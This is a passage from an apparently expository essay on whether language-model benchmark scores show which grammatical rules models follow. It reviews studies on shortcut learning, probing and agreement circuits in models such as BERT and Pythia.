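The first opening does not distinguish between the three rules. The second excludes the most-recent-noun rule but not the first-noun rule. BLiMP's agreement sets cannot exclude the first-noun rule either, because their subject is always the first noun. Only the last opening distinguishes the subject rule from both of the others.

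A model could score perfectly on all four openings and still be following one of several other rules. One such rule is to make the next verb agree with the first noun after the most recent verb, or with the first noun of the sentence if no verb has appeared yet. This rule gives the right form in every row of the table, but it fails on "The key that opens the cabinets", where it selects "cabinets" instead of "key".

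Bayes' rule describes what a score can contribute:

$$\frac{P(r \mid \text{answers})}{P(q \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid r)}{P(\text{answers} \mid q)} \cdot \frac{P(r)}{P(q)}$$

When the two rules agree on every item, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the test does not change the odds. Any reason to favour the subject rule has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the system learns.

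### Training data that fits two rules

A learner faces the same problem with its training data. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) give the example of someone who hears the word "blick" applied to a blue triangle. The word could mean "triangle" or "blue object", and which meaning the person infers depends on the example and on the person's tendency to favor some kinds of meaning over others, called an inductive bias. Researchers can measure a system's inductive bias by training it on data that fits two rules and then testing it on items where the two rules lead to different answers.

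McCoy and colleagues trained small pre-transformer networks to turn statements into questions, using artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 75 words. Every question in the training data fitted two rules, one that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The test used statements such as "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The main-clause rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while the other rule gives a question that starts with "Don't".

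The second task was to change past-tense sentences to the present. The training data fitted both a rule that the verb agrees with its subject and a rule that it agrees with the most recent noun. Test sentences such as "My zebra by the yaks swam" distinguish the two rules, because agreement with "zebra" gives "swims" and agreement with "yaks" gives "swim".

| Network | Ordinary question test | Main-clause rule on separating questions | Subject rule on separating verbs |
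|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, content-based attention | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, content-based attention | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| LSTM, content-based attention | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| GRU, location-based attention | 77% | 78% | 0% |
| Tree-based network | 96% | 99% | 94% |

(The figures are medians over 100 training runs. The GRU, like the LSTM, is a type of recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time.)

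The first three networks performed indistinguishably on the ordinary test but very differently on the separating questions. Chance also mattered, since runs of the simple recurrent network with content-based attention ranged from 17% to 90% in their use of the main-clause rule, even though they differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

Two of the sequential networks mostly moved the right auxiliary when forming questions, but the last column shows that they made the verb agree with the most recent noun. McCoy and colleagues conclude that neither network has a general preference for sentence structure over word order, and they leave open what produced the correct questions. The only network that followed the structural rule in both tasks received the correct parse of each sentence and used it to organise its computation. With incorrect trees, its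 results fell to 5% and 7%.

The sequential networks were capable of learning the structural rule. When the training data fitted only that rule, a sequential GRU put the right auxiliary first in every question and chose the right main verb 91% of the time. When the data were ambiguous, it learned the other rule instead.

In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained a GRU on both tasks together. The question data fitted only the main-clause rule, and all the sentences contained auxiliaries. The GRU's use of the subject rule rose from 4% to 99%, suggesting that learning had transferred from one task to the other. However, the question data also contained statements like "My zebras by the yak do read", which demonstrate correct agreement directly, so McCoy and colleagues consider the apparent transfer likely to be spurious.

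*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) extended this design to pretrained transformers with a dataset called MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set). In each task, a model sorts sentences into two classes. During training, a linguistic feature and a surface feature always occur together. For example, every sentence in one class might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain "the" somewhere before "a". The test sentences have one feature without the other, so the model's labels show which one it learned.

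Pairing four linguistic features with five surface features gives 20 ambiguous tasks. Nine control tasks test each feature when no other feature competes with it. The controls matter because a model that cannot represent the linguistic feature can only use the surface one. According to the study's subtitle, the transformer RoBERTa acquires a preference for linguistic generalisations "(eventually)".

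### Equal scores on a standard test

Researchers had deliberately made the training data for the networks above ambiguous. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports a similar division with ordinary data. The paper describes fine-tuning one pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

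On ordinary MNLI pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a diagnostic set built around three shortcuts. The simplest is to answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This gives the right answer for "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", but the wrong one for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like the last one, which require only telling subject from object, the runs scored between 0% and 66%, averaging 19%.

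Guessing would earn 50%, so even the best run did not make the distinction reliably. The runs seem to have differed in how strongly they relied on the shortcut. This reliance is easy to see in the passive sentences in HANS, where the runs answered "implies" for nearly every pair. Every run scored at least 99% when that answer was correct, and no run scored above 4% when it was not, as in "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers".

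Comparing the runs' answers on each MNLI sentence pair would hardly have exposed the problem. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs, and all 100 runs labeled 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly. Such a comparison can distinguish the candidate rules only on pairs where those rules give different labels.

The split between runs also appears in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. Grouping the models by their accuracy on the word-overlap pairs gave essentially the same two groups as grouping them by loss basin. A basin is a region of weight settings with low training error, separated from other such regions by settings with higher error. Training had therefore produced at least two distinct kinds of solution with the same MNLI score.

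### Models trained on as much text as a child hears

Some of these early systems were tiny, and BERT had been fine-tuned for a task where shortcuts work well. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* brings together results from the BabyLM Challenge and related studies, in which models learned from natural text.

In one of those studies, from 2023, Yedetore and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on 9.6 million words of conversation with children and then gave them the question test. The transformer favoured the main-clause rule in 26% of the separating cases, and the LSTM in 15%. (One passage in the retrospective describes these models as preferring the structural rule, but its table and its conclusions give the opposite result.)

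The retrospective also lists MSGS scores on a scale from −1, where a model always follows the surface feature, to 1, where it always follows the linguistic one. ELC-BERT, a winner of the first challenge, makes an instructive comparison:

| Training text | BLiMP accuracy | MSGS score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 80% | −0.01 |
| 100 million words | 85% | 0.10 |

Most of the other models in that challenge had negative MSGS scores. ELC-BERT chose the grammatical sentence in at least four out of five pairs but showed almost no preference for linguistic features over surface ones.

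A model may score near zero because it follows the linguistic feature in some tasks and the surface feature in others, or because it learned a third property that coincided with both in training. It is less likely that a model of this kind cannot represent the linguistic features. In *Mini Minds* (2023), two small models from the same challenge scored above 0.9 on the control tasks, with one exception, and lower on the ambiguous ones.

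BLiMP also tests a model without further training, whereas MSGS fine-tunes it first. Fine-tuning might make a model depend on the order of "the" and "a" even if that order has little effect on its ordinary predictions. MSGS scores are therefore better evidence of what a model tends to learn when fine-tuned than of how it got its BLiMP score.

Scores on PoSH-Bench, which tests constructions from the debate about innate grammar, add less evidence than they might seem to. GPT-2 models trained on 10 to 50 million words of partly child-directed text scored between 64% and 69%. The retrospective treats PoSH-Bench as harder than BLiMP, but at 10 million words GPT-2 scored 65% on PoSH-Bench and 66% on BLiMP, though the two scores come from models trained on different collections. The results for question formation are more informative, because the models stayed close to chance regardless of how much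 text they were trained on.

The retrospective concludes that such models neither refute nor confirm Chomsky's argument for innate grammar. Their results are also a poor guide to current large models. Trillions of words of training data probably include many sentences that distinguish the main-clause rule from its rival, which makes the data much less ambiguous on this point.

### Sentence patterns in place of meaning

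A model can also rely on grammatical form where it should rely on meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own syntactic template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. In one example, the model had to supply the country that completed the sentence "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with".

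Shaib and colleagues then changed the wording in four ways. They replaced important words with synonyms or antonyms, inserted random words with the same parts of speech, or paraphrased the sentence with a different structure. They also tested every version with the template of another kind of fact, for instance by asking for a country in the sentence pattern for genres. The table gives accuracy with a fact's own template first and with another template second:

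| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

The models did about as well when prompts used antonyms as when they used synonyms, but much worse when a prompt used another fact's template. Shaib and colleagues infer that the models had tied sentence patterns to subject areas strongly enough for the pattern to override the meaning. Larger models did better on paraphrases of a fact's own template, but neither size nor instruction tuning removed the drop caused by using another fact's template.

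The row with random words complicates this interpretation. Those sentences keep the part-of-speech pattern, yet accuracy with the right template was no higher than 24%, so the pattern alone was not enough. The antonym versions replaced only some of the words, so the models may have relied on the remaining words, or on a combination of words and pattern. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that depends on the pattern should do well with both antonyms and random words, and one that depends on particular words should do badly with both. The OLMo models fit neither description, because they did well with antonyms but badly with random words.

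The design also made the template useful for answering correctly. Shaib and colleagues kept the wording neutral to avoid revealing the subject area. A sentence linking a person to a place could therefore be about birth, death or citizenship, and in the training data the template was the main clue to which one was meant. Swapping the template removed that clue, so some of the drop may reflect ambiguous questions.

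Shaib and colleagues also tested models without training them further. On a task of classifying the sentiment of short messages, accuracy with synonyms fell from 85% in-domain to 48% cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. But in this test, they counted a template as in-domain for an item if the model had answered correctly with the template's original wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. A model that answers consistently when a few words change will show a drop under this definition, whatever caused its original mistakes. They describe the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results as speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the relevant data. The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence because it fixed the link between templates and facts in advance.

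### What better tests can rule out

One reply is that researchers just need better tests. They can use "The guards knew the key to the cabinets" to distinguish the subject rule from the first-noun rule without looking inside the model. If a system gets 20 such items right, that rules out the first-noun rule and also guessing, which would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts (2<sup>−20</sup>).

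The reply is right about rules that someone has named, but adding more sentences of the same type does not make it right about other rules. Replacing the nouns in "The guards knew the key to the cabinets" could produce thousands of items, and the rule that uses the first noun after the most recent verb would get them all right. The sentence "The key that opens the cabinets is missing" would do more to exclude that rule than all of them. The number of different structures in a test therefore matters more than the number of sentences.

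Diagnostic sets are also limited to the shortcuts their designers thought of. HANS targets three shortcuts, and MSGS covers five surface features. Few people would have thought to include the rule that counts words ending in "s", although it solves most of one BLiMP set.

The question-forming networks show how considering only two rules can mislead. The simple recurrent network moved the main auxiliary more often than the first one, which counts against the first-auxiliary rule. With no other candidates, the main-clause rule would have seemed to be the answer until the agreement task made that unlikely. The complete outputs had already hinted that the main-clause rule described the networks' choice of first word better than their method. The tree-based network produced 69% of the separating questions correctly in full, but the other networks McCoy and colleagues tested got almost none completely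 right, even when they usually chose the right first word.

Early features pose a similar difficulty for behavioural tests. If a feature active on "politician" shifts only the model's overall preference, comparing "rejected" with "arrived" will not reveal it. Changing the noun might, but only a researcher who already suspected the noun would think to try that. Researchers can find rival explanations that nobody had considered by looking inside the model, although several mechanisms may fit the results of the same interventions.

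### Whether the other rules are wrong

All the experiments so far treat one rule as correct and the others as shortcuts. Some linguists reject that division. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that natural languages do not consist of rules that apply to every noun or verb alike. In their constructionist account, speakers learn a large network of constructions, which pair a form with a function. A construction can be a word, an idiom or a pattern with open slots, and its use depends on frequency, similarity and context.

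The pattern "X is the new Y" allows new combinations, such as "Semiconductor chips are the new oil", but not every noun fits. "Orange is the new oil" makes little sense. Similarly, "told" and "proclaimed" are both verbs of speaking, but "She told them something" is normal English and "She proclaimed them something" is not. A rule that refers only to nouns and verbs would allow all of these sentences.

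People's judgements are graded as well. CoLA's labels are binary, but Weissweiler and colleagues cite Juzek's finding that people's ratings for part of the dataset varied systematically between the extremes. In a study by Dąbrowska, people without training in linguistics were more sensitive than linguists to the particular words in sentences with long-distance dependencies.

The choice between graded and binary judgements can reverse a conclusion about models. Dentella and colleagues compared models against fixed labels and found a poor match. Hu and colleagues instead compared probability-based scores with the human judgements from the same study and found a strong positive correlation.

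If the constructionists are right, a competent speaker's grammar should also depend on particular words, so word detectors inside a model are not a sign of failure. Garden-path sentences support this point even without constructionism, because speakers must learn whether each verb can take an object.

People also break the rules used as the standard in these tests. Speakers sometimes produce sentences like "The key to the cabinets are missing", in which the verb agrees with the attractor, "cabinets", so an occasional error like this does not distinguish a model from a person. Readers also settle for partial or inconsistent parses. For example, they may understand that the boy smiled but still believe that he fed the chicken.

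HANS includes all three garden-path types. In one item, the model must decide whether "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" implies "The actors presented the doctors". It does not, but the BERT runs answered such pairs correctly only 6% of the time on average. Many readers might make the same mistake, so the low score alone does not show that BERT processes these sentences differently from people.

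The underdetermination argument still holds despite the objection because it does not depend on which rule is right. A speaker with a network of graded constructions and a program with a single subject rule could both score 100% on BLiMP's agreement sets. A constructionist therefore could not use that score as evidence for constructions, any more than someone else could use it as evidence for rules.

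Test items on which candidate rules give different answers can still provide evidence about which rule a model follows, provided the conclusion is limited to those rules. The sequential networks, for example, did not follow the subject rule in "My zebra by the yaks swam". Determining whether they also differ from people normally requires human responses to the same items. In this case the difference is plain, since people make occasional attractor errors, while these networks chose the most recent noun almost every time. The BERT runs that took "The doctor visited the lawyer" to imply "The lawyer visited the doctor" also failed at something people find easy.

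The MSGS training labels fit both features, so it is not quite accurate to call a model wrong for learning the order of "the" and "a". The results show which feature the model tends to learn when either one fits the labels, and that finding does not depend on a theory of grammar.

The label "spurious" needs similar care when applied to early features. Constructionists would have no reason to exclude the association between politicians and signing bills from knowledge of English. But a feature that made the object reading more likely after "arrived" because the noun was "politician" would be hard to defend on either account.

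## Whether scores track mechanisms across models and during training

Researchers who measured BLiMP scores and internal activity in the same models found almost no relation between the two across models. If the scores reflected how well models represent sentence structure, models with better internal representations should have scored higher. During training, the internal mechanism kept changing long after the score had levelled off, so a stable score does not show that a model has settled on one way of doing the task.

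### Probing 32 models for sentence structure

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of a text from another model's internal activity. If a very simple probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity contains that information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian et al., 2025) probed 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and masked models such as RoBERTa. The probes test for a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", "prints" and "Nina" depend on the verb "aggravate", and "vase" depends on "prints".

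The first of their three probes multiplies the activity **h** at each word by a matrix *B*. Training adjusts *B* until the squared distance between two words matches the number of links *d* between them in the tree:

$$\|B(\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j)\|^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

If the probe works, "aggravate" is closer to "prints" than to "vase", although "vase" is next to it in the sentence. Joining the words with the shortest set of links then gives a predicted tree. The probe's score is the share of true links that the predicted tree includes, so finding four of the six links in this sentence would score 67%. The second probe does the same task but can only rotate and rescale the activity. The third predicts which word each word depends on, so its score also depends on the direction of each link.

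The probes learned from about 40,000 parsed sentences in a standard collection of English text. Agarwal and colleagues then applied them to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and fitted a straight line through 32 points, one for each model:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the probe's average score on a model's activity, and *y* is the model's BLiMP accuracy.

| Probe | Slope β<sub>1</sub> | *p*-value | Adjusted R² |
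|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between words | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Distance, rotation and scaling only | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head of each word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means a model whose tree is 10 points more accurate would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. Adjusted R² is roughly the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains, and it can fall slightly below zero when the line explains nothing. None of the three relations is statistically significant.

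With only 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, and the models' overall BLiMP scores vary little. The result is evidence against a strong relation, but a weak one could easily have gone undetected.

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the 13 phenomena into which they divide BLiMP. Running 13 tests increases the risk of a false positive, so they applied a correction that raised the significance threshold to a correlation of about 0.5. Only anaphor agreement ("Many girls insulted herself") met this threshold, and only with the two distance probes. For subject-verb agreement, where one would expect the syntax tree to matter a great deal, all three slopes were slightly negative.

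They distrust the anaphor result because of a fourth probe, added as a control. It is trained to recover how similar two words are according to GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of the sentence. Recovering that similarity needs no syntax, yet the control predicted accuracy on irregular forms ("Aaron broken the unicycle") about as well as the distance probes predicted accuracy on anaphor agreement. The adjusted R² was 0.30 for the control and 0.27 and 0.36 for the distance probes. An isolated match between one probe and one phenomenon is therefore poor evidence that syntax explains the scores.

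However, the control does not explain the anaphor result. In the regression tables of Agarwal and colleagues, it has no relation to accuracy on anaphor agreement, and adding it alongside the distance probes barely changes their slopes. The paper's other reason for caution is more convincing: most models score close to 100% on anaphor agreement, so the slope depends on differences of a few points.

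An average over the whole tree might also hide whether the probe found the one link that matters, such as the link between "prints" and "aggravate" in the sentence about the prints. Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult BLiMP sets, two on agreement and two on question words, and checked whether the models chose correctly on the sentences where the first probe found the relevant link. In three of the sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60% of the time for most models. If a probe and a model were each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, they would match 52% of the time.

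Comparing sentences within each model gave a similar result. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had five or more models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right than for the pairs they got wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing fails to reveal the knowledge behind the scores, and they recommend tests like BLiMP as the standard for syntactic competence. But the missing correlation could come from a flaw in either measure, or both. The probes may miss information that models use, and BLiMP accuracy may depend on much besides syntactic trees, as the results for n-gram models and simple rules suggest.

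A third possibility is that all 32 models represent subjects well enough, and differ in accuracy because of rare words or odd content. The correlation across models would then be close to zero even if every model relied on its tree. The result therefore doesn't pre-empt the question of whether models use the structure that probes find, although Agarwal and colleagues think it does. That question is about cause and effect within one model, and answering it requires an intervention.

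### A direction for grammaticality

Probes can also look for grammaticality itself. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim did this for 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They averaged a model's final-layer activity over grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted:

$$\boldsymbol{\theta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{grammatical}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

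The probe classifies a new sentence with activity **x** as grammatical if **θ** · **x** is positive. It is built from only two averages, so it has little capacity to learn the task on its own. Li and Kim usually took **x** from the punctuation mark at the end of the sentence. They first subtracted the average activity for that mark, so that the probe could not use the difference between a full stop and a question mark.

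They computed **θ** from examples in linguistics publications and tested it on BLiMP. A probe counted as successful on a set if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted with shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. Probes succeeded on 63 of the 67 sets in Qwen3-14B but only 9 in Pythia-14m. Pythia-14m still gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability more often than chance, so a model can have some success on BLiMP without a direction that this method can find.

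Li and Kim compared the probe with probabilities more directly by counting the pairs in which the grammatical sentence lay further along **θ**. In the smallest models, the probe scored up to 13.4 points lower than comparing probabilities. The gap narrowed as models grew, and in some of the larger ones the probe scored up to 6.9 points higher. The probe did better on some BLiMP sets in nearly every model, while probability did consistently better on others. Li and Kim infer that a model can represent a grammatical distinction that its predictions do not fully reflect. If so, benchmark scores can underestimate what a model represents as well as overestimate it.

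The direction also appeared when the error did. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error arises at "likes". Probes fitted to activity at the word before the error were within three points of chance, while probes fitted at the error succeeded in all 25 models on at least some sets. In some sets the two versions already differ in wording before the error, so the near-chance result is a useful check that the probes were not simply detecting the wording.

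Grammatical sentences also tend to be more probable, so **θ** might be a direction for probability. To test this, Li and Kim fitted probes to grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of the range and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that tracked probability should then have failed on ordinary test sentences, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points for any model.

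They also checked **θ** against other properties that make sentences sound better or worse, such as plausibility and truth. Probes for grammaticality transferred to these properties in 11% of cases, compared with 56% between BLiMP sets. Removing the shared part of the two directions hardly affected the results.

The probability experiment rules out the simplest alternative, that **θ** tracks a sentence's total probability, but not a related one, that it tracks unexpected words. A short ungrammatical sentence made of common words can be more probable than a long grammatical one and still contain one very unexpected word. If the activity just after that word reflects how unexpected it was, **θ** could pick this up even after the researchers have reversed the usual relation between grammaticality and total probability.

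Li and Kim acknowledge that they do not know how the models arrive at this distinction or whether it depends on syntactic structure. They also did not test whether altering the activity along **θ** changes the models' predictions. It might not, since Hardy and Padó mostly failed to isolate error detectors by ablation.

### Following agreement through training

Models differ in size, design and training text, which can affect comparisons between them. Following one model through its training avoids this. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, examined saved versions of Pythia-410m from ten training runs with different random seeds, and of Pythia-1b from one run. Training lasted 143,000 steps.

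The test paired openings such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". A pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right verb form after both, so a model that always preferred one form would score zero. At steps 256 and 512, the models always favoured the singular, and each got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, the ten Pythia-410m runs had a median accuracy of 96.9%, and Pythia-1b scored 99.0%.

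After that, accuracy changed little and, if anything, fell, ending at a median of 91.7% for Pythia-410m and 94.8% for Pythia-1b. Yao and colleagues find the decline somewhat mysterious. The errors at the end of training occurred in sentences with attractors, so the models may have become more easily misled by the nearby noun.

To find the parts responsible, they measured how strongly a model prefers the right verb. Let *b* be one sentence of a pair and *s* the other. The gap *G* is the average log odds in favour of the verb form that suits *b*. A good model has a positive gap *G*<sup>b</sup> when its input is *b* and a negative gap *G*<sup>s</sup> when its input is *s*. For a set of components *C*,

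$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^{b}} \qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the researchers replace *C*'s activity with its average. Sufficiency is how far the gap moves towards its value for *s* when they run the model on *b* but give *C* the activity it has on *s*.

The last version of Pythia-1b has gaps of 3.48 and −3.48. Averaging the activity of its most important attention head, one of the parallel units that pass information between words, lowers the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 67%. Inserting the head's activity from the other sentence changes the gap to −1.25, so its sufficiency is 68%.

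Here, a component is sufficient if it can change the answer while the rest of the model keeps running. It does not have to be able to produce the answer alone. Faithfulness is tested differently, by removing everything outside the circuit.

Yao and colleagues ranked the individual neurons active at the subject noun by a gradient-based estimate of their influence. They then estimated how many of the top-ranked neurons it takes for both measures to reach 50%:

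| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410m, median of ten runs | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| Pythia-410m, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Pythia-410m, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| Pythia-410m, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |

Most of the reduction in the number of neurons needed came after the models had learned to choose the right verb. In four of the ten Pythia-410m runs, however, the number was higher at the last step than at step 50,000.

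In most runs, the later neurons came from the earlier set. All 21 neurons in Pythia-1b's set at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end. So training mainly narrowed the set of neurons these models used, rather than repeatedly replacing it.

Seed 3 is an exception. Its error rose suddenly around step 83,000 of training, and none of the 12 neurons from step 50,000 appear in its final set of 30. The rise did not affect its agreement behaviour, so the scores alone would not have shown that a different group of neurons had taken over.

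### From one attention head to another

The heads that carry the subject's number to the end of the phrase changed as well. In Pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 did most of this at first, and a head in layer 13 gradually replaced them. The table gives the smaller of each head's necessity and sufficiency:

| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
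| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Yao and colleagues changed each neuron's activity with and without holding a head fixed, to find out which head the neuron worked through. Any effect that disappeared when they held the head fixed must have passed through it. Many of the important neurons switched from the layer-15 route to the layer-13 route as training went on.

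Such a switch is common but not universal. In four of the ten Pythia-410m runs, the most important head at step 2,000 was still the most important at the end of training, but no run kept the same top three heads.

Even so, the early mechanism is not spurious, because it uses the subject's number, as the grammatical rule requires. When Yao and colleagues restricted their swaps to particular words, they found that the two layer-15 heads get the number almost entirely from the subject noun. The layer-13 head also gets it mainly from the subject, though by the end of training part of the information comes from the following preposition, which has picked it up from the subject. Pythia-1b therefore switched from one route to another while still relying on the subject's number.

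The large early set of neurons might still have worked in a cruder way. Many of these hundreds of neurons could, for instance, have responded only to particular nouns. Yao and colleagues compare the trend to cases in which a network first memorises its training examples and later finds a more compact and general solution, but they tested new nouns only on the final circuit. Running the same test on the neurons from step 2,000 would help determine whether the later mechanism is more general or only smaller.

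Their data also have some bearing on early features. In these sentences, the subject is the first relevant word, and only "The" comes before it. Necessity and sufficiency, like patching, cannot detect a neuron at "The". The ranking score can, because it compares activity with zero. At the end of Pythia-1b's training, no neuron at the first "The" scored above 0.004, while the highest score at the subject was 0.396.

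The low scores suggest that, in this model and task, neurons at "The" hardly affect the model's sensitivity to the subject's number. They could still shift its overall preference for one verb, because the score measures support for the correct verb, averaged over singular and plural subjects. A neuron that always favoured "are" would help with plural subjects and do equal harm with singular ones, so its average score would be close to zero.

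### What the final circuit does

Yao and colleagues then reduced Pythia-1b's final mechanism to 18 neurons and the layer-13 head. Ten of the neurons respond to plural nouns at the subject position. One in layer 5 has an average activity of 3.3 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on singular nouns and non-nouns. At this stage the circuit seems to represent a singular subject mainly by the absence of plural activity.

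The head carries the subject's number along a single direction in its 256-dimensional output. Yao and colleagues found this direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method trained to find a direction where an intervention has the same effect as changing a chosen variable. Changing only that direction had about as much effect as changing the whole head, and changing everything else in the head had almost none.

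The last eight neurons act on the choice of verb. Three promote the correct form and five work against it. Averaging out those five strengthened the model's preference for the correct verb by about a quarter.

Yao and colleagues selected some of the neurons by hand and acknowledge making several judgement calls. They do not regard the circuit as complete. It leaves out, among other things, neurons at the preposition and the weaker head in layer 15. It did, however, work on kinds of sentences that they had not used to find it:

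| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| 80 Wikipedia examples, such as "The origins of Imagism" | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency also stayed above 80% with 13 new subject nouns and with 36 new verbs. It fell to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The full model preferred the right verb at least as strongly in these sentences as in the originals, so components outside the circuit must contribute more there. Yao and colleagues suspect that the last eight neurons are specific to predictions made directly after a noun. The same model can therefore do equally well on two very similar sentences while relying on partly different components.

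The circuit does not explain how the model decides which noun is the subject. Its first ten neurons respond to plural nouns even when the whole input is "The" and one word, so they cannot identify "guard" rather than "doctors" as the subject. The layer-13 head somehow gets the right noun's number, but the experiments change only the subject, so they do not measure how much the second noun, "doctors", interferes.

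One variation rules out the simplest shortcut, which is to match the verb to the first noun. In "At the office, the guard near the doctors", the first noun is "office", but the model's choice of verb followed "guard", and the circuit's sufficiency was 85%. A rule that uses the first noun outside a prepositional phrase would still give the right verb in all these sentences, though it would fail on "The guards knew the key".

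## Evidence that models do use grammatical abstractions

If a model has learned a grammatical relation, and not just word patterns, the same internal components should handle that relation in sentences that look different. In a modest version of this test, Pythia-1b's agreement circuit kept working with relative clauses and new nouns. Stricter versions compare whole families of constructions, and their results vary across areas of grammar.

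### One relation in seven constructions

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes before the subject. Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after "liked" a gap. Adding "him" in the gap would make the sentence ungrammatical, but if "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs an object such as "him".

English has many constructions of this kind, including questions ("Who did the man like?"), clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") and pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was"). In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether Pythia models process seven of them in the same way. Their main results come from the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and two larger versions behaved similarly.

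They used distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that located the subject's number inside Pythia-1b's agreement head. Let **b** be the model's activity at some word of "I know that the man liked", and let **s** be its activity at the same place in the version with "who". DAS learns a direction **a** of length 1 and computes

$$\mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{b} + (\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{a}$$

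This gives **b** as much activity along **a** as **s** has and leaves the rest of **b** unchanged. Training adjusts **a** until the altered model predicts a full stop in the sentence with "that". Boguraev and colleagues trained such directions on six constructions and applied them to the seventh. If the model processed the seventh using unrelated activity, the directions should have little effect there.

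They measured the effect as a change in log odds. Suppose (with invented numbers) that "him" is four times as probable as the full stop before the change, and the full stop is five times as probable as "him" afterwards. The odds have changed by a factor of 20, so the score is ln 20, or about 3.

Two controls received the same treatment. One was subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but has no gap. The other compared verbs such as "ran" and "liked", which are also followed by a full stop or "him" but involve no filler. A direction that only made full stops more likely would also have worked on this second control. In one-clause sentences, transfer to the left-out constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position from the filler to the verb.

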